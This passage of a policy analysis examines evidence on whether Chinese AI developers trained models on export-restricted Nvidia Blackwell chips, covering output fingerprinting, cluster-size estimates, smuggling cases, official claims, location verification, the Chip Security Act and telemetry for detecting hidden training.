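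The classifier was generally less accurate when conditions differed from those in its training. At a batch size it had not seen, it still identified the chip in 97 per cent of cases for one model, but in only 85 and 68 per cent for the other two. When it was trained at one temperature and the service used another, accuracy fell to between 34 and 42 per cent, close to guessing. At temperatures above 0, the researchers had already combined 50 answers to each prompt and found little benefit beyond 10 to 20, so an investigator could not make up for a weak signal simply by asking more often.

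The method also requires the tester to know the model and its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator adds before the user's question. With the right system prompt, accuracy remained about 99.7 per cent at temperature 0. The tester must also build a reference system for every plausible combination of chip and software. A classifier trained only on the H100, A100 and L4 would label even a Huawei chip as one of those three. Wimbauer and colleagues accept that fingerprinting may be impossible for companies that use their own private software, as the largest AI developers do.

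Neither study tested a Blackwell chip, but there is some reason to expect that Blackwell could be distinguished from Hopper. Khattak and Mikaitis's *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) found that when the tensor cores multiply 8-bit numbers, which many services use to save memory and time, the B200 keeps 25 binary places in the intermediate sum, while the H100 and H200 keep 13. However, the H100 and H200 had the same arithmetic, as did the B200 and a Blackwell workstation card. An output fingerprint might therefore reveal a chip's generation without revealing the specific product.

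### One chip with several fingerprints

An older experiment illustrates the main accuracy problem. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, wanted to make a stolen model unusable on the wrong chip. One of their ideas was to derive a secret key from a chip's rounding errors, so they ran the same small calculation on 17 types of Nvidia GPU and turned the errors into a string of letters and digits. These are the first four characters for some of the chips under two versions of PyTorch (each with its own version of CUDA):

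| Chip | PyTorch 1.13 | PyTorch 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 NVL | 834a | 8399 |
| A40 | 5bcb | 6808 |
| RTX A6000 | 5bcb | 6808 |
| RTX 3090 Ti | 5bcb | 6808 |
| L40S | 5d5b | bb51 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | 5d5b | bb51 |
| RTX A4000 | 3979 | ef21 |
| RTX 4000 Ada | 3979 | 4141 |

Clifford and colleagues ran 16 chips under both software versions, and every chip's fingerprint differed between the two. One of the chips was the H100 NVL, a variant of the H100 for ordinary servers. An investigator who had recorded its fingerprint under the old software would not recognise the chip after an update.

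Different chips can also share a fingerprint. The A40 is a data-centre chip and the RTX 3090 Ti is a gaming chip, but their results are identical under both software versions. The RTX A4000 and RTX 4000 Ada belong to different generations, but only the newer version distinguishes them. According to Nvidia's specifications, the chips in each matching group have the same number of SMs (84, 142 or 48, depending on the group). The software probably uses that number to decide how to divide the calculation. If so, output fingerprints may often fail to distinguish the same chips that traces in the weights cannot, such as the H100 SXM and the H200.

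A full language model performs many more kinds of calculation than this test, so its answers may distinguish some of the chips that match here. Its answers would also depend on more parts of the software. An investigator can account for this by building reference systems for many software versions, but the number of systems needed grows quickly. Three chips, four engine versions, three attention programs and five batch sizes make 180 combinations.

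### What changes in a live service

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a public LLM service can give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0. Cankaya's results suggest that one reason is the number of requests in a batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. The answers therefore seem to vary at random to a user, although each calculation is repeatable.

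DeepSeek may have made its service easier to fingerprint. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek's technical report on V4 describes software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. If DeepSeek runs this software on its public service, the answers will no longer vary with the load, and the chip's effect on them should be clearer.

Detecting that a service has changed is easier than identifying its chip. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends the same short prompt and compares the probabilities for a single token, allowing for their normal variation. A switch to different chips can shift these probabilities, but so can a software update or further training. An investigator could run such checks regularly, at very little cost, to decide when to look more closely.

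An operator can also hide its chips fairly easily. It can withhold probabilities, or add enough random noise to change some of the close decisions. Wimbauer and colleagues think most everyday uses could tolerate the noise, though medical and safety-critical systems might not. They consider limiting the number of prompts the easiest defence, but a tester could get round the limit by opening several accounts.

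### Training chips and serving chips

Even a perfect output fingerprint would identify only the chip that produced the answer. The finished weights are the same whichever chip runs them, and these methods do not link rounding errors in an answer to the hardware that trained the model. The trace that DePue found in published weights comes from the start of training, so the two kinds of fingerprint can correctly point to different chips.

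DeepSeek, for example, uses Huawei's Ascend chips for more than experiments. On 1 December 2026 it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on these chips, which TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes as production code. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports DeepSeek's statement that the system already handles large-scale traffic from real users. On machines with Ascend 950DT chips, the typical wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, with prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens.

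An investigator who tested V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's own service might therefore identify a Huawei chip, but would be wrong to conclude that DeepSeek didn't need Nvidia. Unemployment Labs matched the starting weights of an earlier model, V4-Flash, to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek could be serving its models on Huawei chips to keep its Nvidia chips for training. Epoch AI's best guess, based on job advertisements, is that Chinese developers use domestic chips fairly often for serving but rarely for pre-training large models.

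Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028 or even 2027. If DeepSeek moves serving to Huawei's chips before training, tests of its answers will become less and less useful for detecting its use of restricted chips.

Open-weight models add another complication, because many companies besides the developer may be serving them. DeepSeek publishes V4.1 Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run the model commercially. *API-TAIL* (2026), which tests whether hosts secretly substitute another model, examined 26 honest services for just two open-weight models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to different hosts. It found that the hosts ran the models in different ways. A fingerprint could therefore correctly identify a Blackwell chip that a host in Texas is legally using to run one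 of DeepSeek's models.

A tester therefore has to know whose hardware produced the answers. The most useful result for an investigator would be a clear Blackwell fingerprint in answers from a Chinese developer's own service. That would be evidence that the developer currently has access to Blackwell chips, which a trace in old weights cannot provide. It would not show whether the chips were in China or rented abroad. A negative result would be much weaker evidence, since the developer could use all its Blackwell chips for training and none to serve the public.

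False alarms would also be a problem in any wide search. Suppose an agency tested 100 services, five of which used Blackwell, with a method that correctly classified 97 per cent of both Blackwell and other services. It would flag about five real cases and three false ones, so more than a third of its alarms would be wrong. At the 58 per cent accuracy that Wimbauer and colleagues measured at temperature 0.9, most alarms would be false. The agency could use such results to choose which companies to question, but would need other evidence before accusing any.

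Output fingerprints are more useful for checking a specific claim about which chip is serving a model. If a data centre in Malaysia told BIS that it was running a particular open-weight model on H200s, an investigator could build that system, send both the same prompts and compare the answers. The investigator would have to test only one chip, and could ask the operator to disclose its software and batch sizes. A clear mismatch would give BIS a reason to ask more questions. A match could not rule out that the answers came from an H100, or that the data centre also had Blackwell chips that did not serve the public.

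## Corroborating the signature with other public records

A thread count recovered from a model's weights can show that a developer used Blackwell chips, but not how many it had, who owned them or where they were. Investigators have to look for the rest in technical reports, code, purchase records, court cases and official statements. The number of chips is the easiest to estimate, because it depends largely on the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on.

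### From a model's size to a number of chips

The estimate divides the total work of training by the work one chip can do during the run:

chips = (6 × active parameters × training tokens) / (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. Many recent models send each token through only a few of their parts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, so an analyst who put the larger number into the formula would overestimate the cluster's size about eighteenfold. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is usually well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

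DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) supplies most of the inputs. The company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with H800 chips, which have a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose they reached 35 per cent of that speed for 54 days:

- The training needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.29 × 10²⁴.
- Each chip could do 989 trillion × 0.35 × 4.67 million seconds, or about 1.62 × 10²¹ operations.
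- Dividing the two gives about 2,030 chips.

DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. The estimate partly depends on that figure, because the 54 days come from dividing DeepSeek's 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training by 2,048 chips. The example therefore mainly tests whether 35 per cent is a reasonable utilisation. An outsider who had to assume a run of two to three months would have estimated between 1,200 and 1,800 chips, which is too low but still a useful guide to the scale.

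DeepSeek later reported utilisation of 38.9 or 43.7 per cent in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), depending on how much of the attention calculation is counted. Both figures are above 35 per cent because the rule of six operations per weight leaves attention out. An analyst who put 43.7 per cent into the formula would get about 1,630 chips, a fifth too few, so the utilisation figure has to be based on the same count of operations as the formula.

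### How large were the Blackwell clusters?

Unemployment Labs applied the same method to five of the six models that match Blackwell. It assumed 35 per cent utilisation and a run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Model | Fewest chips | Best estimate | Most chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
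| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

DeepSeek has published enough information for others to check two of these rows. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as for DeepSeek-V3. A GB200 can perform about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the formula gives about 2,100 chips for a two-month run and 1,400 for a three-month run. The best estimate in the table is close to the two-month figure.

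For V4-Flash, with 13 billion active weights and 32 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 650 to 870 B200s. Unemployment Labs' best estimate is higher, perhaps because it allows for a lower real speed or work that the formula omits. Both results are well inside the published range.

The ranges are wide because errors in utilisation and time multiply. If V4-Pro's chips ran at 50 per cent utilisation for four months, DeepSeek needed about 750 of them. If they ran at 20 per cent for six and a half weeks, it needed about 5,000. Both are possible, since a company that has just switched to a new type of chip may take months to use it efficiently. If a developer has not published the number of training tokens, the analyst has to guess that too.

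All of these figures assume training on Blackwell chips. The formula cannot test this assumption, because enough slower chips can do the same work. About 5,400 H800s could have trained V4-Pro in two months. A cluster estimate is therefore not evidence for any of the four claims by itself, but it can help judge whether a known supply of chips would have been large enough. For instance, all five best estimates are above the threshold of about 333 B200s at which BIS's new rule on remote access begins to require a licence.

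The estimates also leave out a lot of computing. DeepSeek's figures for V3 exclude its earlier research and experiments. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then combined their abilities in a single model, which takes extra chip time. A company's total stock of chips could be much larger than the cluster it used for its final training run.

Unemployment Labs puts the cost of buying the hardware at roughly $70,000 per chip, which makes the five clusters together worth more than half a billion dollars. A developer that rented a cluster for three months would have paid far less, so an investigator who looks only for purchases of that size could miss the rental.

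### What developers disclose

The report on DeepSeek-V3 has a section on the company's computing clusters, but the report on V4 does not. The V4 report describes testing a communication technique on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, but that test does not show which chips trained the model. DeepSeek named its hardware when it was using H800s, which it could have bought lawfully before October 2023, and became less forthcoming with the models whose signatures match Blackwell chips. Moonshot likewise disclosed H800s for its earlier Kimi models.

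This looks like selective disclosure, though silence is common even among companies with nothing to hide. No general rule requires developers to name their chips, and Ríos and colleagues found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40 per cent of popular open models. For closed models, they note that Epoch AI's database lists hardware for only 38 per cent. If, for example, 40 per cent of developers with lawful chips and 95 per cent of those with smuggled chips said nothing about them, silence would raise the odds of smuggling by a factor of only about 2.4.

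Companies can also be selective about what they say. A Chinese developer may want to publicize its use of domestic chips, as Zhipu did in its job advertisements. Epoch AI points out that such advertisements don't show how close a company is to doing without foreign chips, because they give no figures for how much computing power the company has or how it uses that power.

A developer's statement naming the chips supports the claim that it used them and, if the statement is specific, that it used them to train the model. Such statements rarely include the chips' location. They are most convincing when they go against the developer's interest, as when it admits to using a restricted chip.

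### Clues in Tencent's code

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined what the Chinese technology company Tencent had revealed about its hardware. Tencent released the language model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024 and stated in the accompanying files that it had trained the model on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the American export limits of the time. Tencent had named the A100 for an image model released that May. The A100 was restricted by then but had been legal to sell in China until 2022.

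The researchers then asked how much they could have learned from the code alone. They narrowed down the possible chips step by step:

1. The training scripts use NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between chips, which points to Nvidia.
2. They use a number format called bfloat16, which Nvidia chips have supported for training only since the Ampere generation.
3. They let chips exchange data directly over a network, a feature that Nvidia officially limits to its data-centre products.

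This left a handful of data-centre chips, including the A100, H100 and H20, which the code could not distinguish. The NCCL step is also weaker than it seems, because AMD's equivalent library accepts the same setting names. And a company may publish a tidied version of its code rather than the version it ran.

In the code, Gupta and colleagues also found detailed network settings that cloud customers can rarely change, which suggested that Tencent was using its own machines. They checked ten cloud providers and found none that rented out H20s. This is reasonable evidence that Tencent controlled the chips, though it does not show their exact location.

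An analyst could test Tencent's statement more directly by looking for a trace in the weights. The H20 has 78 SMs, so it would assign pseudorandom numbers differently from an H100, which has 132. If enough of Hunyuan-Large's starting values survive, the analyst should be able to tell whether they were generated on an H20.

### Do efficient models make the controls pointless?

Gupta and colleagues conclude from the Tencent case that hardware-based export controls are futile. In their view, Chinese companies can get restricted chips by stockpiling them before a ban, smuggling them or renting them abroad. Better software also lets companies train leading models on weaker chips that the rules allow. They suggest that Washington should instead identify the uses of AI that threaten public safety and measure how well models trained on limited hardware perform at them.

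If the paper's argument is right, it matters much less whether a model carries a Blackwell trace. But part of that argument rests on the misleading claim that the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance. By Nvidia's figures, the H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second against the H100's 989 trillion, or 15 per cent. At the same utilisation, a developer would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H100 in a training run. Tencent's achievement shows that this is possible, but it could still be expensive.

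DeepSeek's own account also suggests that the controls had an effect. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that the company designed a network for V3 that could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". The paper does not name the rules, and a company might blame regulation when the real limit was its budget. Still, DeepSeek's efficient methods would presumably have achieved more on a larger cluster.

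Moonshot's behaviour in 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) describes the company as looking for more Blackwell chips to train a model significantly larger than Kimi K3. The company would have little reason to seek more chips if better software could easily replace them. The evidence supports a weaker version of the paper's argument: some restricted chips get through and companies can partly work around the controls, but doing so costs money and limits the scale of training.

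### Purchase records

A purchase record can provide details that weights lack, such as a buyer's name, a date and a quantity. Yang (2026) reported on 19 November in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that such records existed for Chinese universities under American restrictions. The nonprofit C4ADS had found at least 56 restricted chips in Chinese government procurement records.

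Records like these support the claims about chip type and control, and can come close to showing that someone broke the law. A buyer on the Entity List may need a licence even for goods that other Chinese buyers can receive without one. But a tender or contract does not prove that the seller delivered, and a Chinese reseller may have imported the chips before the restriction began. An investigator would want a delivery note or a serial number, which the manufacturer could match to its sales records.

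Purchase records provide very little evidence about who trained leading models. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 on 56 H800s would have taken more than five years at the speed DeepSeek achieved. Procurement rules require public universities to publish tenders, but private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot generally don't have to. The most detailed records are therefore for the buyers least likely to have trained the six models.

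### Smuggling prosecutions and estimates

In four cases brought since November 2025, American prosecutors describe much the same smuggling route, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). A front company buys the chips, false paperwork hides the real customer, and a broker sends the chips on to China, often through Southeast Asia.

| Case | Chips or servers | Amount in the charges |
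|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | Servers with B200s and H200s | $510 million forwarded to China |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Servers sent through Kuala Lumpur | $300 million |
| Hao Global, Texas | H100s and H200s, labelled as items such as "adapter modules" | $160 million exported or attempted |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s intercepted | $3.89 million in payments |

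The amounts total about $974 million, but they measure different things. The Texas figure includes attempted exports, and the Florida figure covers payments rather than the value of the chips. The amounts are also allegations unless a defendant has pleaded guilty or been convicted.

Charges like these are the best public evidence that somebody broke the law, because they concern particular shipments and what the participants knew. They are also evidence about the type of chip and its destination. They do not usually show who ended up using the chips or for what.

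The Supermicro case is the most relevant to DePue's finding because it includes Blackwell chips. If all $510 million had been spent on Blackwell chips at $70,000 each, it would have bought about 7,300, more than the best estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 combined. Both models match the B200's layout, but so would any other model started on a B200 or B300, and Dennis does not name either developer as a customer when describing the case. To connect either developer to the case, an investigator would need to show that servers from this route reached that developer before it began training.

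Estimates of total smuggling depend on a guess about how much remains hidden. If these four cases represented half of all diverted hardware by value, the total would be about $1.9 billion, or 28,000 chips at $70,000 each. If they represented a tenth, the total would be about 139,000 chips. Both chip counts would be higher if some of the hardware were cheaper Hopper and Ampere chips.

An independent check could start from legal exports. An investigator could add up the chips shipped to a country such as Malaysia, subtract those installed in identifiable data centres there, and ask what happened to the rest. This avoids guessing how often smugglers get caught, but chips in warehouses or unfinished buildings could look like smuggled ones.

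By Unemployment Labs' best estimates, the five clusters have at most about 9,250 chips in total. Even the lower figure of 28,000 is about three times that, so smuggling could have supplied all of them. Renting could also account for them, since the Malaysian site reportedly being equipped for ByteDance would hold about 36,000 Blackwell chips. Supply estimates therefore don't help an investigator choose between the two explanations.

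### What officials have alleged

Officials can make claims about where chips are and who owns them because they may have intelligence that outsiders lack and cannot examine. In February 2026, when the official quoted by Reuters said DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were in Inner Mongolia, Nvidia declined to comment and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Nvidia, which had called earlier reports of smuggling "far-fetched", has an interest in playing down smuggling, and an administration that wants stricter enforcement has an interest in drawing attention to it.

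The official's statement covered chip type, training and location, and would imply a violation unless someone had a licence. DePue's later reading supports the part about chip type. The official could not have learned this from the published weights, because DeepSeek released V4 two months after the official spoke. However, nothing public confirms the location in Inner Mongolia, and the official could be right about the chips but wrong about where they were.

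In July, Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had "acquired" servers with GB300s and had "accessed" others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). The two allegations differ legally because selling the servers to a Chinese company required a licence wherever they were, but renting chips in Thailand could have been lawful at the time. His claim about training is weaker than his claims about access because he qualified it with "likely".

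Several news sites carried the allegation, which can make it seem to have been confirmed several times. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, also cites the US government as the source of the claims that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds. An investigator should count articles that repeat one official's post as a single piece of evidence.

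### Putting the records together for Moonshot

Moonshot has the fullest public record of the four developers, because reporters uncovered several more of its attempts to obtain chips in November 2026. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company had signed a deal to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026) summarised a CNBC report that the company had wanted to rent at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described this as using a loophole in American law. Later that month Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia after BIS announced its rule on remote access, according to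 The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

| Evidence | Chip type used | Did the training | Place or control | Law broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace in Kimi K3's weights | GB200 or GB300 | Probable | No evidence | No evidence |
| Kratsios's statement | GB300 | "Likely" | Owned servers; access in Thailand | Possible, mainly for the servers |
| Documents on 32 servers | B300, if genuine and delivered | No evidence | Rented in China | Likely, unless someone had a licence |
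| Search for chips in Europe | No evidence of use | No evidence | Intended rental | No evidence |
| Abandoned Indonesian deal | No evidence of use | No evidence | Intended access | No evidence |

The documents about the 32 servers are potentially the most serious for an export-control case, because they would place Blackwell chips in China. But the servers don't explain Kimi K3. They would normally hold eight chips each, or 256 in total, which on Unemployment Labs' best estimate would have needed about two years to train K3. The B300 also has 148 SMs, while K3's weights match 152. The servers could better explain the small part of Kimi K2.7-Code that matches a B200 or B300, but only if Moonshot had them, or similar ones, by the time it made that part.

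The 8,000 chips in Europe would have been plenty for another model of K3's size, and they fit plans for the larger K4 better. But neither the European search nor the Indonesian deal can account for a model that Moonshot had already released in July.

This leaves K3's own cluster unidentified. Nvidia sells GB300s mainly in racks of 72, so 2,000 to 3,000 chips would fill roughly 28 to 42 racks. At about 130 kilowatts per rack, the cluster would draw around 4 to 5 megawatts, too little to stand out among commercial data centres. An investigator would do better to look for a lease or invoice for that many racks, dated early enough for Moonshot to have trained K3 on them before July 2026. A lease in Thailand would support Kratsios's account of rented chips, while an invoice for servers delivered to Moonshot would be evidence of a sale that needed a licence.

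## Checking chips and data centres directly

The invoice or lease that would identify Kimi K3's cluster may never become public. An investigator could also seek information from the chips themselves, or from the companies that own them and rent them out. Researchers have proposed ways to check where a chip is, whether it is training a model, and how a developer produced a particular set of weights. These checks could provide evidence about location, control and training that the pattern in K3's weights cannot. But each check needs someone's cooperation, and several depend on security features that today's chips lack.

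### Measuring distance by delay

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a message within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond / 2

A location check based on this limit works as follows:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
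2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its silicon and sends the result back.
3. The landmark times the reply and checks the signature with the chip's public key.

Because the number is new, the owner cannot prepare a reply in advance. The signature stops a computer closer to the landmark from answering in the chip's place. Forwarding the message through a nearby computer doesn't help a smuggler either, because the message still has to travel to the chip and back.

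Real replies take longer than the formula assumes, because cables take detours and routers have queues. A chip 300 kilometres away might take 6 milliseconds to reply, which would put it within 600 kilometres. Such delays, including any the owner adds on purpose, can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that deliberate delays would produce a suspiciously large area of possible locations, possibly the whole globe, which would itself give officials a reason to investigate.

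How quickly a chip must reply to rule out China depends on how far the landmark is from China. Suppose a company says its servers are in the Malaysian state of Johor, next to Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore would be quick enough, because Sanya, the nearest sizeable Chinese city, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. If the landmark were in Bangkok, the chip would have to reply within about 8 milliseconds, because the southern tip of Yunnan province is only about 830 kilometres from there. Alternatively, it could also reply to a second landmark whose circle excludes Yunnan.

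*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the precision of such methods at between 10 and 1,000 kilometres. Enforcing export controls often requires knowing only which country a chip is in. GPS is accurate to within about 100 metres, but satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them.

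### How a location check can fail

Some methods estimate distance more precisely by using typical internet speeds instead of the physical limit. If a verifier assumed that messages in a certain region cover only 100 kilometres per millisecond after detours and queues, it would place a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds within 500 kilometres. But an owner with a private fibre line could send messages faster than that and keep the chip almost 1,000 kilometres away. IAPS describes this weakness, which the simple formula avoids. However, the formula assumes that signals travel through fibre. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster, so a very cautious verifier would take a 10-millisecond reply to mean that the chip could be up to 1,500 kilometres away.

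A smuggler could also try to steal the chip's key and put it in a computer near the landmark. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip itself and is very small and hard to remove. A government might be able to remove it with specialised tools. But a smuggler would have to do this for every chip, and a cluster like K3's probably has more than 2,000.

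A missing reply is the hardest result to interpret. The chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network without an internet connection. If officials tracked 500,000 chips and 1 per cent failed to reply each month for innocent reasons, they would have 5,000 cases a month to investigate.

The technical costs look small by comparison. IAPS estimates that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and the operator could rent the servers from cloud companies. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, expects that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. These estimates don't include the staff needed to follow up on suspicious results, and BIS already has few people to do this.

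A successful check would provide evidence of a chip's location, which a model's weights cannot, but it would not show which model the chip was used for. If a GB300 in Thailand passed the check, an investigator would know where it was but would still need other evidence that it had been used for Kimi K3.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a legal requirement for such checks since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a statement from the office of Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million by 2031.

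Supporters then tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for this group of chip measures in early December. The negotiated text, released late on 8 December, includes the Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article that cites the South China Morning Post. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

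The committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including inspections and signals from the chip, so it may not require delay-based checks. The department would have a year from the Act's passage to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. It could add stronger mechanisms later, but Rehman calculates that these might not become compulsory until about four years after passage. Rehman also objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move the chips back for the day, much as the smuggler in Malaysia filled a data centre for inspectors.

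In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but the company's own product suggests that at least a basic version is feasible.

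The Act would do less about chips that are already abroad. Its main requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, according to the amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2026). A server already in a Thai data centre would apparently fall outside the requirement until it changed hands or crossed a border.

### Nvidia's requirement for cloud providers

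On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent GPUs to AI developers. The software lets a customer verify the identity and location of its chips for BIS audits. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

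Nvidia introduced the software in 2025, and its use had been largely voluntary until now, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips that smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025, by one estimate, and the companies that volunteered were probably the least likely to smuggle. Making the software compulsory should extend it to some of the companies that didn't volunteer.

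Nvidia has the most influence over companies that want to keep buying from it. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia have to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A smuggler who buys servers through a false customer and never contacts Nvidia again has no such reason to cooperate. The requirement, as announced, also doesn't cover a buyer that says it wants the chips for its own business rather than to rent out.

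If a provider follows the rules, the software could confirm that its chips stayed in Thailand. But it wouldn't show whether Moonshot was renting those chips over the internet, because they would still be where the provider had declared. Finding Moonshot would require checking the provider's customers.

### Telling training from other work

A chip's location and tenant don't show whether it is training a model or serving one to users. The two tasks use power and memory differently, and telemetry might reveal the difference without exposing the model or its data.

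Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. They recorded nine measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their 1,404 runs covered training, serving and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Of the 867 training runs, 421 were designed to disguise the training. The researchers then used these records to build a classifier to detect training runs.

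| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All nine GPU models together | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false alarms |
| A GPU model absent from the classifier's training data | 100% accuracy for eight models; 99.4% or 99.8% for the B200 |
| An unfamiliar disguise, average over all types except those based on the classifier's design | 95.2% accuracy |
| An unfamiliar disguise spread over several GPUs | At least 99.6% detected |
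| An unfamiliar disguise based on the classifier's design | 43–87% detected |

(The paper gives both figures for the B200.) The near-perfect results on unfamiliar GPUs are encouraging, because an inspector will not always have earlier data from the newest chip. But the classifier was tested on new hardware more than on new behaviour, since it had probably seen most of the same programs running on the other eight GPU models.

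The false-alarm rate is a bigger problem in practice than it sounds, because the classifier judged 30-second stretches and a day contains 2,880 of them. If errors occurred at random, a chip never used for training would trigger about 88 alarms a day. Real errors probably cluster in a few kinds of work, so an inspector would need to look at patterns over hours or days and raise the threshold for an alarm.

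Training is hard to hide because it uses roughly three times as much energy per token as serving. After the model makes its predictions, the chip has to calculate how every weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the predictions did. A developer can spread out the energy use by mixing training with other work or leaving the chips idle, but this slows the run down. A two-month training run would take more than three years if the chips were idle 95 per cent of the time.

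The most successful disguises required the developer to know the classifier's design. In one, the developer ran a copy of the classifier alongside the training and switched to other work whenever the copy began to flag the run. Such tactics evaded an earlier version of the classifier up to 94 per cent of the time. After the researchers retrained it on some of these tactics, it detected between 43 and 87 per cent of runs that used a tactic left out of the retraining. An agency that relied on a classifier like this would have to keep the design secret, which would make the classifier's results harder to defend in court.

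Monitoring also depends on readings that nobody has tampered with. A cloud provider can monitor its tenants fairly easily because it controls the machines, but a government that wants to monitor the provider cannot assume it has that control. Rahman and Tajdari say the chip would need protected measurements, signed reports and a way to prove that nobody had altered the monitoring software. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026), current chips fall short of these requirements. Even on an H100, someone with full control of the server can reset, fake or suppress the readings.

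Monfared and colleagues therefore looked for measurements that don't require trusting the chip or the server. They give the GPU a task and time the answer. If the chip is already busy, it should take longer. The paper describes four such probes:

- puzzles that keep many parallel threads and much of the memory busy;
- long chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before;
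- multiplications of large tables of numbers, the main work in running a language model;
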